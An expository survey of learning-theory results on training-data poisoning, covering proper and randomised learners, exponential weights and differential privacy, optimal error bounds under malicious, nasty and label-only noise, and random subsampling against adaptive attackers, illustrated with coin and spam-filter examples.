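A learner is proper if it always returns a rule from its own class and improper if it may return something else. Voting is proper for the spam filter because a vote among cutoffs gives the same result as the median cutoff. Voting among halfspaces is usually improper. For example, a vote among three straight lines in the plane can produce a boundary with corners, which no single line can reproduce. The combined model can be harder to interpret, and each prediction may require running hundreds of models.

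Hanneke and colleagues give a proper version of their learner for classes with a finite projection number. The projection number is the smallest ℓ such that, for any collection of rules in the class, one rule in the class agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than 1/ℓ of them disagree with it. For halfspaces, the projection number equals d. In the plane, d = 3, so for any collection of lines, one line matches the majority vote at every point where fewer than a third of them disagree with it.

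The proper learner returns such a rule, but it can rely on the vote only where the majority is large. It therefore needs more blocks, so that the attacker corrupts a smaller share of them. This makes each block smaller and its model less accurate. For halfspaces, the adversarial risk is at most 20ηd³, compared with 42ηd for the improper vote. With d = 10, guaranteeing a risk of at most 10 per cent allows the attacker one example in 4,200 if the learner is improper, but only one in 200,000 if it is proper. It is unknown whether the extra factor is necessary, because the only lower bound for proper learners is the general bound of order dη for all learners.

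Proper learners can do much better if the inputs are spread evenly. Gao and colleagues consider planes through the origin and inputs drawn uniformly from the surface of a sphere in d dimensions. A plane that mislabels a point at angle θ from the true boundary must be tilted from that boundary by at least θ, so it mislabels at least θ/π of clean inputs. An attacker can offset a difference in training error of at most 2η, so apart from sampling error, only points within an angle of 2πη of the boundary are vulnerable. On the two circles, by contrast, a plane can mislabel any target and still agree with the true rule on nearly all the other data.

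When the dimension d is high, most points on a sphere lie within an angle of order 1/√d of any given plane through its centre, so η must be much smaller than 1/√d. In 100 dimensions, the theorem covers an attacker who alters up to about one example in 5,000. On at least 99 per cent of training sets, the learner that picks the plane with the fewest mistakes still labels 99 per cent of points correctly, whatever the attacker does. These figures require a training set large enough that every plane's training error is within two millionths of its true error.

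## What does random training gain against an attacker with a chosen target?

When labels are noisy, random training removes the worst weakness of deterministic learners, which is that an attacker who alters a vanishing share of the data can push their error to twice OPT on some distribution. Chornomaz and colleagues proved that a randomised learner can keep its excess error, the amount above OPT, to order √(dη) up to logarithmic factors on any data distribution, so the excess shrinks to zero along with η. They also proved that no learner can guarantee a lower order. Hanneke and colleagues had left open whether randomness could help in this way.

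Random training helps only in the agnostic case. If some rule fits the clean data perfectly, a deterministic vote already achieves an error of order dη, and the matching lower bound also holds for randomised learners.

### Replacing a jump with a ramp

In the coin problem, a learner that predicts the majority side is fragile because its prediction jumps from tails to heads as the share of heads passes 1/2.

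A randomised learner can instead predict heads with a probability that rises linearly from 0 to 1 as the observed share of heads goes from 1/2 − w to 1/2 + w. For now, assume that the attacker cannot see the learner's random bits.

Suppose the coin comes up heads with probability 1/2 + u, where u is at least 0, so OPT is 1/2 − u. With many tosses, the observed share of heads is close to 1/2 + u, and the attacker can move it by η in either direction. If the next toss is heads, the attacker moves the share down, and if it is tails, up. As long as the share stays on the ramp, the learner's error is

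(1/2 + u) · [1/2 − (u − η)/(2w)] + (1/2 − u) · [1/2 + (u + η)/(2w)] = 1/2 + (η − 2u²)/(2w).

Subtracting OPT leaves an excess error of u − u²/w + η/(2w). This is largest at u = w/2, where it equals

w/4 + η/(2w).

The first term is the accuracy the learner loses even without an attack, because it sometimes predicts the less likely side. The second is the error the attacker adds. A wider ramp increases the first term and reduces the second. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at w = √(2η), which gives a worst excess error of √(η/2). For η = 0.01, the ramp runs from about 0.36 to 0.64, and the worst excess error is about 0.07.

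The table compares this ramp with the majority learner, for 10,000 tosses and 100 alterations.

| Probability of heads | OPT | Majority under attack | Ramp under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The ramp does worse than the majority on three of these five coins, but it protects against the worst case. If the learner knew that the coin was not close to fair, it would do better with the majority. Without that knowledge, every deterministic learner may face a coin on which it is almost always wrong.

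The same change helps the filter when readers mark newsletters as spam half the time. Newsletters make up about 1,000 of its 10,000 training messages, so altering 100 of them changes a tenth. The best ramp for that share has w ≈ 0.45. With this ramp, the filter under attack errs on about 61 per cent of newsletters instead of nearly all of them. Its overall error rises from 0.05 to about 0.06, while the deterministic filter's rises to 0.10.

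Chornomaz and colleagues point out that, instead of computing a ramp explicitly, a learner can pick a small random subsample, of order 1/η tosses, and predict the majority side within it. With a subsample of 19 tosses, for example, the probability of predicting heads follows an S-shaped curve whose slope in the middle is almost the same as the ramp's for η = 0.01. The method works because reversing a majority among k tosses usually takes about √k alterations, and a subsample of this size contains about one altered toss or fewer on average.

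### Why no learner can do much better

Any learner that predicts well for coins on both sides of 1/2 must change its prediction somewhere in between, and the attacker can exploit the place where it changes. Let F(p) be the probability that the learner predicts heads after clean tosses of a coin with heads probability p. We start with η = 0.01 and coins with p = 0.43 and p = 0.57.

If F(0.57) is below 3/4, the learner predicts the less likely side of that coin more than a quarter of the time. Each such prediction adds 0.57 − 0.43 = 0.14 to the error, so the excess error is at least 0.035 even without an attack. The same holds if F(0.43) is above 1/4.

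Otherwise F rises by at least 1/2 between 0.43 and 0.57. If we divide this range into seven steps of width 0.02, F rises by at least 1/14 over at least one of them. The attacker chooses the coin at the centre of that step and alters about 1 per cent of the tosses, so that the tosses look as if they came from the coin at the lower end of the step when the next toss is heads, and from the coin at the upper end when it is tails. For a fair coin, this makes the error 1/2 plus half the rise in F over the step. For any other coin, the excess error is at least half the rise. The excess error is therefore at least 1/28, or about 0.036.

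So for every learner there is a coin on which its excess error is at least about 0.035, half of what the ramp guarantees. The same argument for other values of η gives a bound of order √η. Shifting a coin's probability by η takes ηn alterations on average, but the exact number varies, so the argument needs a small correction that vanishes as n grows.

### Many coins and growing samples

Chornomaz and colleagues extend the bound to a class with VC dimension d by taking d inputs that the class can label in every possible way and treating each as a separate coin with its own heads probability. Each training example is a toss of a randomly chosen coin, so each coin gets about n/d tosses. The attacker knows which coin the learner will be tested on and can use all ηn alterations on it, changing a fraction dη of its tosses. Replacing η with dη in the one-coin bound gives √(dη).

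This reasoning has a gap, because the learner might infer one coin's probability from the others. If the attacker gave all d coins the same hard probability, for example, the learner could estimate it from the tosses the attacker left unchanged. To prevent this, the attacker draws each coin's probability independently from one distribution that is hard for every learner.

The seven steps above give such a distribution for an attacker who can alter 1 per cent of a coin's tosses. Half the time, the heads probability is 0.43 or 0.57, each equally likely. Otherwise it is the centre of one of the seven steps (0.44, 0.46 and so on up to 0.56). The difference D = F(0.57) − F(0.43) measures how well the learner tells the two outer coins apart. The outer coins contribute 0.035(1 − D) to the average excess error, and the others contribute at least D/28. The sum is at least 0.034 for every possible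 D, so even a learner that knows this distribution cannot do better.

Even when the distribution is fixed, the excess error of a learner trained on poisoned data may not go to zero as the sample grows. Lower bounds in learning theory usually don't show this, because they choose a new hard distribution for each sample size. The list of probabilities above is finite and does not depend on n, so there are finitely many ways to assign them to d coins. At every large sample size, at least one assignment is hard for the learner, so some assignment must be hard at infinitely many sample sizes. On clean data, by contrast, a good learner's excess error on any fixed set of coins goes to zero as the number of tosses grows.

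### From coins to general rules

The simplest way to extend the subsampling idea to other classes is to train an ordinary learner on a random subsample. Gao and colleagues did this for what they call weak attackers, who do not see the random bits. When the attacker may alter k of n examples, the learner trains on √(n/k) examples picked at random, the same number as in each block of their voting learner. So the chance that any of the picked examples is altered is at most √(k/n).

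When η stays constant, this method doesn't reach the best rate, which is of order √(dη). An agnostic learner trained on m clean examples has an excess error of order √(d/m), and the subsample contains an altered example with probability up to mη. The best choice of m balances the two and gives an excess error of order (dη)^(1/3). Ignoring constants, dη = 0.001 gives an excess error of 0.1, compared with 0.03 at the best rate. The gap arises because the analysis counts the prediction as wrong whenever the subsample contains an altered example. One altered toss usually doesn't change a majority vote on coin tosses, but one altered example might change a general learner's prediction.

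Chornomaz and colleagues instead make the choice of rule itself random. Suppose first that the class has a finite number M of rules. The learner computes each rule's training error and picks a rule with probability proportional to

exp(−λ · training error).

A larger λ more strongly favours rules with few training mistakes. At λ = 0, all rules are equally likely, and as λ grows, the learner approaches one that always picks the rule with the fewest mistakes. In the coin problem, where the two rules are "always heads" and "always tails", the probability of predicting heads follows a smooth S-shaped curve that serves the same purpose as the ramp.

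Two bounds determine the best λ. The first limits what an attacker can do. Altering a share η of the examples changes each rule's training error by at most η, so it multiplies or divides each rule's weight by at most e^(λη). The total weight of the rules that block a given target message changes by at most the same factor, as does the total weight of the rules that let it through. The odds of blocking the message therefore change by a factor of at most e^(2λη). A probability changes by at most a quarter of the change in its log odds, so the attacker can change the probability of blocking the message by at most λη/2. The published proof uses a looser bound of 4λη, which does not affect the rate.

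The second bound limits the loss of accuracy. Let W be the sum of all the weights, so that a rule with training error L has probability e^(−λL)/W. Averaging e^(λL) over the learner's choice then gives M/W, because the exponentials cancel. Since W is at least the weight of the best rule, this average is at most M·e^(λ·L_best). The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials, so

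average training error ≤ L_best + (ln M)/λ.

The two terms add up to λη/2 + (ln M)/λ. This sum is smallest at λ = √(2 ln M/η), where it equals √(2η ln M). The usual sampling error also applies, and it shrinks as n grows.

For example, suppose a filter chooses among 100 cutoffs and the attacker may alter one example in 1,000. Then λ is about 96, and each of the two terms is at most 0.048. A cutoff with a training error of 2 per cent is about 18 times as likely to be picked as one with 5 per cent. The attacker can narrow the gap from 3 percentage points to 2.8, which lowers the ratio only to about 15.

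### Classes with infinitely many rules

If the class is infinite, ln M is infinite too, so the learner first reduces the class to a finite list.

1. Split the training set into two halves and draw about √(d/(4η)) examples at random from the first half.
2. Ignore their labels. Group together all rules that agree on these inputs, and keep one rule from each group.
3. Measure the training error of each remaining rule on the second half, and pick one with the exponential weights.

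By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class with VC dimension d can label k inputs in at most (ek/d)^d ways. For d = 4 and η = 0.0001, the subsample has 100 examples and the list has at most about 21 million rules, a number whose natural logarithm is about 17. In general, ln M is of order d, up to a logarithmic factor, so the loss of accuracy is about d/λ and the total loss is of order √(dη).

The subsample has to be small enough that it probably contains no altered examples, but large enough to represent the class. Even if the attacker makes every alteration in the first half, the chance that the subsample contains an altered example is at most √(dη). Two rules that agree on k random inputs usually disagree on at most a share of order d/k of all inputs, up to a logarithmic factor. For this subsample, that share is also of order √(dη), so at least one rule on the list is nearly as good as the best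 in the class. Building a representative list takes only about d/ε examples, while estimating the error of every rule to within ε would take about d/ε², too many to be likely to avoid the altered ones.

The result is much stronger as a statement about rates than as a guarantee for a particular system. The proven bound on the excess error is 36·√(dη)·ln(e/(dη)), which exceeds 1 unless dη is below about four in a million. The ramp suggests that the true constants are far smaller. The list of rules can also be too long to search. With d = 10 and η = 0.00001, the bound on its length is about 2 × 10²¹. Chornomaz and colleagues ignore computing time and study only what the data allow.

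Random training is also not always the better choice. The deterministic vote's error is at most a constant times OPT plus a term of order dη, while the randomised learner's is at most OPT plus a term of order √(dη). The deterministic guarantee is better when OPT is much smaller than √(dη), and the randomised learner has the advantage when the labels are so noisy that a multiple of OPT would be a large error.

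### Differential privacy

The exponential weights come from research on differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006 to limit what an algorithm's output can reveal about any one person in its data. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one person's record changes the probability of any set of outputs by a factor of at most e^ε. One standard method, the exponential mechanism, achieves this by picking an output with exponential weights.

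The same condition limits poisoning. If one replacement changes every probability by a factor of at most e^ε, then k replacements change it by a factor of at most e^(kε), a property called group privacy. For the finite class above, one replacement changes a training error by at most 1/n, so ε is 2λ/n, or about 0.019 when λ = 96 and n = 10,000. Ten replacements then raise the probability of any bad event by a factor of at most 1.21, for example from 1 per cent to 1.21 per cent.

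The protection weakens quickly as kε grows. For a learner with ε = 1, the factor for ten alterations is e^10, or about 22,000, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. A learner can therefore give individuals meaningful protection and still have no proven resistance to more than a few altered examples.

Differential privacy is also stricter than a defense against an attacker with a chosen target needs to be. It covers every training set and every output, while the defense needs stable predictions only for most clean training sets and most test points. A deterministic learner that uses its data can never be differentially private, because for some training set, replacing one example changes the probability of an output from 0 to 1. Deterministic voting still resists poisoning when some rule fits the clean data. The learner for infinite classes also falls slightly short of the strict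 definition, because changing an example in its subsample can add a rule to the list that could not have appeared before.

### When the attacker sees the random bits

For some learners, the protection disappears when the random bits are public. If the attacker knows which 19 tosses the learner will use, altering at most ten of them decides the majority, so an attacker with a budget of 100 always succeeds.

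Chornomaz and colleagues avoid this by using the random bits differently. They convert any learner that is safe with private bits into one that has the same guarantee when the bits are public. The new learner draws a single number r uniformly between 0 and 1. Given a training set S and a test point x, it predicts 1 exactly when r is at most q(S, x), the probability that the original learner predicts 1.

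Suppose the true label is 1. With private bits, the attacker's best choice is the permitted training set with the lowest q, and the learner errs with probability 1 minus that q. With public bits, the attacker knows r, but the same training set is still the best choice. If r is at most the lowest q, it is also at most the q of every other permitted set, so no alteration works. Averaged over r, the probability of an error is therefore the same as with private bits, although the attacker now knows in advance whether an attack will succeed. The same argument holds for label 0, with the highest q in place of the lowest.

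This construction couples the predictions across training sets by using the same r for all of them, in a way that makes them differ as little as possible. For the coin, the learner draws a threshold uniformly between 0.36 and 0.64, announces it, and predicts heads if the share of heads reaches it. When the next toss is heads, the attack gains only if the threshold is at most 0.01 below the coin's probability of heads. That happens about 3.5 per cent of the time, so the attack gains as much as it does against the private ramp.

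The new learner may have to output a rule outside its class. With exponential weights, it predicts 1 when the rules that predict 1 hold at least a random share r of the total weight. Such a weighted vote over cutoffs is itself a cutoff, but one over halfspaces usually isn't a halfspace.

### What this means for a published seed

The guarantee with public bits holds only if the data distribution is fixed before the learner draws r, or independently of r. The learner may then publish r before the attacker alters any data. If someone can choose the distribution after seeing r, the learner is effectively deterministic, and the theorem of Hanneke and colleagues applies. In the coin problem, the attacker would pick a coin whose heads probability equals the published threshold.

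A company that publishes one seed and reuses it for years is closer to this second case. The guarantee still holds for data that are independent of the seed, but it does not cover an attacker who can influence which kinds of inputs occur and how noisy their labels are.

Publishing the seed also changes which targets are at risk, even if the average risk stays the same. Suppose a filter handles many borderline kinds of mail and uses the ramp for η = 0.01 on each, and the attacker can alter 1 per cent of the examples of the kind they target. If the random bits stay private, the attacker can raise the chance of an error by about 3.5 percentage points on any kind. If one published threshold applies to all of them, most kinds are safe, but the attacker can force an error almost every time on the few whose share of spam labels lies within 0.01 of the threshold. The theorem assumes that the target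 is drawn at random from the distribution, so it does not cover an attacker who studies the threshold before choosing a target.

The theorem also does not show that publishing the seed of an ordinary neural network is harmless. The seed typically fixes the initial weights and the order of the training examples, but fixing these does not ensure that similar training sets tend to produce the same prediction. To apply the construction to a network, the owner would have to estimate q by training many networks with different seeds, then compare the share that predict 1 with r.

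## What do random predictions gain against an attacker with no chosen target?

Random predictions halve the lowest error a learner can guarantee under malicious noise and under label-only corruption, and cut it by a quarter under nasty noise. Blanc proved this for an attacker who has no chosen target and wants to cause as many mistakes as possible. The attacker must choose one altered training set for all test inputs, and the error is averaged over those inputs. Blanc also assumes that some rule in the learner's class fits the clean data, so any natural label errors count towards the budget η.

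A deterministic model always gives the same input the same label, while a randomised model assigns a probability to each possible label and draws one at random using those probabilities each time it makes a prediction. If a label has a probability of 70 per cent for some input, the model predicts that label about 70 per cent of the time.

### Two rules that differ on one frequent input

Suppose that identical copies of one newsletter make up 20 per cent of all mail. The filter's class has two rules that differ only on the newsletter, which one marks as spam and the other as legitimate. The training set has 10,000 messages, about 2,000 of them copies of the newsletter, and the attacker may alter 10 per cent of the set.

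The attacker relabels half of the copies. Under either rule, the learner then sees about 1,000 copies with each label, so it cannot tell from the data which rule is true. A deterministic model must give every copy of the newsletter the same label, and under one of the two rules that label is wrong on 20 per cent of mail (2η). A model that flips a fair coin for each copy is wrong on 10 per cent of mail under either rule.

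No model can do better than the coin in this example. If a model calls the newsletter spam with probability q, its errors under the two rules are 0.2(1 − q) and 0.2q. These add up to 0.2, so at least one is 0.1 or more. As Blanc recounts, Bshouty and colleagues used this pair of rules to prove the deterministic bound of 2η and showed that picking the rule with the fewest training mistakes achieves it.

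Under malicious noise, the attacker cannot choose which clean examples to replace, so the numbers change slightly. Suppose the newsletter makes up one ninth of mail. Of 10,000 training messages, about 9,000 are clean, including 1,000 copies of the newsletter, and the attacker turns the other 1,000 into copies with the wrong label. A deterministic model then errs on up to one ninth of mail, or η/(1 − η), and one that flips a coin for the newsletter errs on half of that. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) calls this way of making different truths produce the same data the method of induced distributions, and describes it as a standard technique for proving that learning is impossible.

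*Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* expresses the deterministic limit as a noise rate: no learner can guarantee an error of ε once the rate of malicious noise reaches ε/(1 + ε), however much data it has. If the rate is Δ below that limit, the learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples. Ignoring constants, for ε = 1/9 and d = 10 that is about 2,100 examples when Δ is 0.01, and about 121,000 when Δ is 0.001.

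### The best possible errors

The table gives the lowest error that a learner can guarantee with unlimited data.

| Attack | Deterministic | Randomised | Deterministic, η = 0.1 | Randomised, η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) | η/(2(1 − η)) | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| Nasty noise, input distribution unknown | 2η | 1.5η | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Nasty noise, input distribution known | 2η | η | 0.20 | 0.10 |
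| Labels only | 2η | η | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Blanc's randomised learners need on the order of d/ε² examples to get within ε of the values in the first three rows, and d/ε⁴, up to logarithmic factors, for the last row.

The result in the first row settles a question that Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues left open in 1999. They proved that no learner can achieve less than half the deterministic error under malicious noise, but they could approach that value only with more training examples than there are possible inputs. With a realistic number of examples, they reached six sevenths of the deterministic error, or about 0.095 for η = 0.1.

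### Why nasty noise costs more

The same learner achieves the results in the first two rows. Under nasty noise, its error on the examples the attacker left alone is still at most η/(2(1 − η)). These examples make up a share 1 − η of the clean sample, so they add at most η/2 to the overall error. The learner never sees the clean examples the attacker removed and may be wrong on all of them, which adds at most another η.

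Blanc's lower bound shows that an attacker can force this. Suppose that mail consists of 1,002 different messages, each sent many times. The newsletter makes up about 10 per cent of mail, an advertisement another 10 per cent, and each of the other thousand messages about 0.08 per cent. The class contains every possible way of labelling the messages, and the learner does not know how common each one is. A training set of 10,000 has about 1,000 copies of the newsletter, 1,000 of the advertisement and eight of each of the others.

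The attacker uses the whole budget to alter copies of the advertisement. It gives eight copies the wrong label and replaces the rest with copies of the newsletter, also with the wrong label. The training data then contains 2,000 newsletters with evenly split labels and about eight copies of each of 1,001 other messages.

For the newsletter, the learner can do no better than flip a coin, which misclassifies 5 per cent of all mail. For the other messages, its best choice is to follow the labels, although this misclassifies the advertisement, another 10 per cent of mail. Sometimes predicting against the labels would only increase the error, because doing so on all of these messages would remove 10 percentage points of error on the advertisement but add 80 on the rest.

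A learner given the input distribution can avoid part of this loss. The distribution predicts 1,000 advertisements but the sample contains only eight, so the advertisements' labels are suspect. Flipping a coin for the advertisement as well reduces the total error to 10 per cent.

Blanc's general method for this case estimates, for each rule in the class, how much the attacker must have altered if that rule were true. The estimate includes both labels that contradict the rule and inputs that appear more often than they should. In the example, newsletters make up 20 per cent of the data instead of 10, which already accounts for the full budget. The learner then looks for one randomised model whose disagreement with each rule is no larger than that rule's estimate. For the true rule, the estimate is at most η, apart from sampling error.

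The learner can use an unlabelled sample that the attacker has not tampered with instead of a full description of the input distribution. Blanc gives no efficient algorithm for this case, even for classes where finding the rule with the fewest training mistakes is easy.

### An average can hide a certain error

In the advertisement example, the model's 15 per cent error consists of mistakes on half of all newsletters, on every advertisement and on nothing else. Blanc's bounds limit the number of mistakes but not which messages the model gets wrong, so they don't assure a recipient that a particular message will be classified correctly.

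They also don't cover chosen-target attacks, against which the lowest possible error is of order dη. By contrast, none of the limits in the table increases with d.

### Building the learner for malicious noise

The learner does not know which examples are clean. Blanc deals with this by checking the model against every rule in the class, as if each in turn were the true one. For a given rule, each training example receives a score:

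- If the rule agrees with the example's label, the score is twice the probability that the model predicts the other label.
- If the rule disagrees with the label, the score is −1.

The loss of the model against that rule is the average score. (Blanc's own loss is twice this.) Suppose the model's loss against the true rule is at most 0. The true rule agrees with every clean example, and no altered example scores below −1. If e is the model's average error on the clean examples, then

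2(1 − η)e − η ≤ 0, and so e ≤ η/(2(1 − η)),

which is the value in the table. Since any rule might be the true one, the learner looks for a model whose loss is at most 0 against all of them at once.

Such a model exists by von Neumann's minimax theorem. The loss is linear in the model's probabilities, so we can treat the search as a game in which the learner picks a model and an opponent picks a rule. By the theorem, the learner can guarantee the same result as if the opponent had to move first and announce a weight for each rule. So we only need to find, for any given weights, a model whose weighted average loss is at most 0.

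This can be done one message at a time. Let p be the total weight of the rules that call a message spam, and q the probability that the model does. If the training label is spam, the average score is 2p(1 − q) − (1 − p). If it is legitimate, the average score is 2(1 − p)q − p. Neither is positive when

(3p − 1)/(2p) ≤ q ≤ p/(2(1 − p)).

Drawing one rule according to the weights gives q = p, but near an even split, q has to be about twice as far from one half as p is. So with probability 16/19, Blanc's model draws seven rules and takes their majority vote. Otherwise, it uses a single drawn rule.

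| Weight of rules that say spam (p) | Permitted q | One drawn rule | Blanc's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.591 to 0.611 | 0.55 | 0.599 |
| 0.70 | 0.786 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.846 |
| 0.90 | 0.944 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.982 |

When the rules are almost evenly split, a majority vote of five leans slightly too little toward the larger side and a majority vote of seven slightly too much, so Blanc mixes in single rules to correct the slope. Using few votes also limits how much data the learner needs. Majorities of seven rules have a VC dimension of order d, so a low error on the clean training examples carries over to fresh ones.

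The minimax theorem shows that a good model exists without producing it. Blanc finds one with a short loop:

1. Put all the weight on any one rule.
2. Find the rule against which the current model has the largest loss.
3. If that loss is at most ε, stop. Otherwise, in round t, move a share 2/(t + 2) of the weight to that rule, and return to step 2.

The loop ends after about 1/ε rounds. Step 2 amounts to ordinary training on reweighted data, where an example counts up to three times as much if the current model gets it wrong. Even ordinary training is slow for some classes of rules. Diochnos notes that for monotone conjunctions, rules that require several features to be present together, finding the rule with the fewest mistakes is computationally hard.

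### Why mixtures from the class fall short

A randomised learner cannot reach its best error by drawing a rule at random from its class, whatever probabilities it uses, although a deterministic learner can reach its own best error with a rule from its class.

Suppose there are ten messages, and each rule in the class marks exactly one of them as spam. In the training data, all ten are equally common and all are labeled "legitimate". Malicious noise with η = 0.1 could explain this data in ten ways. In each, a different message is spam but never occurs in clean mail, and the attacker has added every copy of it with a false label.

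A learner that draws a rule from the class draws at least one of the ten rules with probability 0.1 or less. If that rule is the true one, the learner draws a wrong rule at least 90 per cent of the time. Each wrong rule marks one legitimate message as spam, and that message makes up one ninth of clean mail, so the average error is at least 0.1, well above the optimum of 0.056. A majority vote of three different rules makes no mistakes here, since each message gets at most one vote for spam.

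### When only the labels change

When the attacker corrupts only labels, the learner looks for a model that disagrees with each rule on no more of the data than the training labels do. The labels disagree with the true rule on a share η of the data, so the model's error is at most η.

If every input occurred many times, the learner could meet this requirement by memorising the share of spam labels for each message and using that share as its probability. Since most inputs are new, Blanc uses mixtures of larger majorities, each combining on the order of 1/ε² rules. Blanc also shows that the requirement is equivalent to multiaccuracy, a condition from algorithmic fairness research that can keep a model's predictions unbiased on each group in a list.

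No single learner is optimal for both malicious noise and label-only corruption. Suppose the newsletter makes up 15 per cent of the training data and two thirds of its copies are labelled "spam". If an attacker with η = 0.05 added the "legitimate" copies, the newsletter is spam, and an optimal learner must call it spam at least three quarters of the time. If an attacker with η = 0.1 relabelled the "spam" copies, the newsletter is legitimate, and an optimal learner may call it spam at most two thirds of the time. The owner therefore has to decide which attack to prepare for. The learner for malicious noise is a reasonable compromise, because its error under label-only corruption is at most 1.5η, compared with 2η for a deterministic learner.

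### Turning a random model into a fixed one

The deterministic limits rely on a single input that makes up a large share of the data. When no input is common, a fixed model can do almost as well as a random one. The owner flips the model's coin once for every possible input and keeps the results. If no input has a probability above m, Hoeffding's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rises by at most √(m ln(1/δ)/2). For inputs no more common than one in a million and δ = 0.01, the rise is at most 0.15 percentage points. Blanc generates the flips from a short random seed, so the owner need not store one for every input.

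In the first example, this fails because a single flip decides the label for 20 per cent of all mail. But suppose that 20 per cent were a million different newsletters, and each rule still gave them all the same label. The fixed model would label about half spam and half legitimate, in no meaningful pattern, and would misclassify about 10 per cent of all mail whichever rule was true.

Blanc adds that, in practice, a learner has little reason not to memorise the labels of frequent inputs. Memorising helps when most of those labels are right, but not when an attacker has split them evenly. But an owner could check a message by hand if it makes up a fifth of all mail.

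### Losing examples or adding them

*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* examines how much an attacker gains from choosing which clean examples to replace, which is possible only under nasty noise. With unlimited computing time, the best error is of order η under both kinds of noise, so the difference is only a constant factor. The paper therefore focuses on learners that run in polynomial time.

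An attacker gains little from choosing which examples to remove if the learner has to work for every input distribution. Removing a tenth of the data, such as all the advertisements, has the same effect as starting from a distribution without any, which the learner has to handle anyway. Any efficient learner with error τ under malicious noise can therefore be converted into an efficient one with error of about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise. The added η covers the inputs that the attacker removed. For τ = η/(2(1 − η)), the formula gives 1.5η, so Blanc's lower bound shows that no general conversion can do better.

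A learner designed for one known input distribution has no such protection. The paper shows that, for any ratio r, some class can be learned efficiently under malicious noise at a certain rate, but no efficient learner reaches even 51 per cent accuracy on it under nasty noise at 1/r of that rate. The proof assumes, as most cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

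In this class, the inputs fall into two groups. The labels of the first group give the bits of a secret string, with many examples for each bit. The labels of the second group depend on the string but look like coin flips to anyone without it. A malicious attacker trying to hide a bit can only add examples that contradict the genuine ones. The learner detects the contradiction, treats the bit as missing and recovers the string with an error-correcting code. A nasty attacker can change all the examples of a bit and leave no contradiction. Every string in the class contains few ones, so a nasty attacker with a small budget can turn them all into zeros, and the data then contain no information about the string.

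The class is artificial, and the gap is much smaller for learners that ignore contradictory examples. The output of such a learner never changes when the same input is added once with each label. If it tolerates malicious noise at rate η, some efficient learner tolerates nasty noise at any fixed rate below η/2. An attacker who can only add examples can imitate a replacement by adding the clean example's contradiction, which cancels it, and then adding the bad example. Imitating 100 replacements thus takes 200 additions. Under the same cryptographic assumption, the factor of two is unavoidable.

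## Does random subsampling weaken an attacker who sees the data?

Random subsampling removes almost all of the advantage that an attacker gains from seeing the data, as long as the attacker cannot predict which examples the learner will use. This requires the owner to collect far more data than the learner trains on. Subsampling does not prevent damage that could also be done by an oblivious attacker, who alters the distribution before anyone draws the sample.

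### What seeing the sample is worth

Seeing the data first gives an attacker no advantage against some learners. An adaptive attacker, who sees the sample before altering it, can make a majority vote among 10,000 fair bits come out as 1 with probability 0.98 by altering 1 per cent of them. An oblivious attacker can do just as well by raising each bit's probability of being 1 from 0.50 to 0.51.

Blanc and colleagues give an example at the other extreme, a rule that outputs yes when the number of ones is a multiple of 100. On 10,000 fair bits, this happens about 1 per cent of the time. The nearest multiple of 100 is never more than 50 flips away, so the adaptive attacker can always get a yes. The oblivious attacker can move the average number of ones anywhere between 4,900 and 5,100, but the actual number still has a standard deviation of 50, so the chance that it is a multiple of 100 stays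 at about 1 per cent.

That rule is artificial, but Blanc and colleagues also cite a feature-selection method based on the lasso, a standard form of regression. The method succeeds when an oblivious attacker adds examples without seeing the sample, but it often picks the wrong features when the attacker sees the sample first.

The majority vote is safe from this extra danger because it depends on the data only through an average. Learners that use only approximate averages are called statistical-query algorithms, and Blanc and colleagues proved that an adaptive attacker has essentially no advantage over an oblivious one against any of them. For example, if a learner averages a quantity between −1 and 1 over 100,000 examples, an adaptive attacker has at most an e^(−31) chance of pushing that average 0.025 beyond what any oblivious attacker with the same budget could achieve.

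### The subsampling filter

For other learners, Blanc and colleagues proposed a wrapper called the subsampling filter.

1. The owner collects a pool of N examples.
2. The attacker sees the whole pool and alters up to a share η of it.
3. The owner draws s examples at random from the altered pool and trains on those alone.

Suppose the multiple-of-100 rule receives 10,000 bits drawn from a pool of 100 million. The attacker can alter a million bits, enough to set the pool's share of ones anywhere between about 0.49 and 0.51. But the number of ones in the subsample again has a standard deviation of about 50, so the chance of a yes is back to about 1 per cent.

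Random subsampling does not reduce the share of altered examples. If the attacker alters 1 per cent of the pool, a subsample of 1,000 contains about ten altered examples. An attacker who relabels every example of a rare kind of message in the pool has also relabelled every such example in the subsample. A larger pool dilutes the attack only if the number of altered examples stays fixed. A small subsample will then probably contain none of them.

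### Why draws from a large pool look like fresh data

Before any attack, s random draws from a large pool are almost indistinguishable from s fresh draws from the distribution. To prove this, suppose the owner draws with replacement, so the same position in the pool can come up twice. We build two lists, filling the pool only as needed.

- If a draw picks a position for the first time, generate a fresh example, put it in that position and add it to both lists.
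- If a draw picks a position that already holds an example, add that example to the first list and a new fresh example to the second.

The first list is a subsample of the pool and the second consists of s fresh draws. They are identical unless some position comes up twice. There are s(s − 1)/2 pairs of draws, and each pair picks the same position with probability 1/N. The probability of any repeat, and so the total variation distance between the two lists' distributions, is therefore at most

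s(s − 1)/(2N).

For s = 1,000 and N = 100,000,000, this is about 0.005. With a pool of a million it is about 0.5, so the pool has to be much larger than s² for this value to be small.

Drawing without replacement is the same as drawing with replacement given that no position repeats, so the two methods also differ by at most s(s − 1)/(2N), whether the pool is clean or altered.

### What the lemma leaves open

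Drawing with replacement from an altered pool is the same as drawing independently from the uniform distribution over that pool. So an adaptive attack on the pool, followed by subsampling, amounts to an oblivious attack on the uniform distribution over the clean pool. The attacker might still exploit accidental features of this pool that the true distribution lacks. The lemma does not rule this out, because it concerns draws from a clean pool, while the attacker chooses the alterations after seeing the pool.

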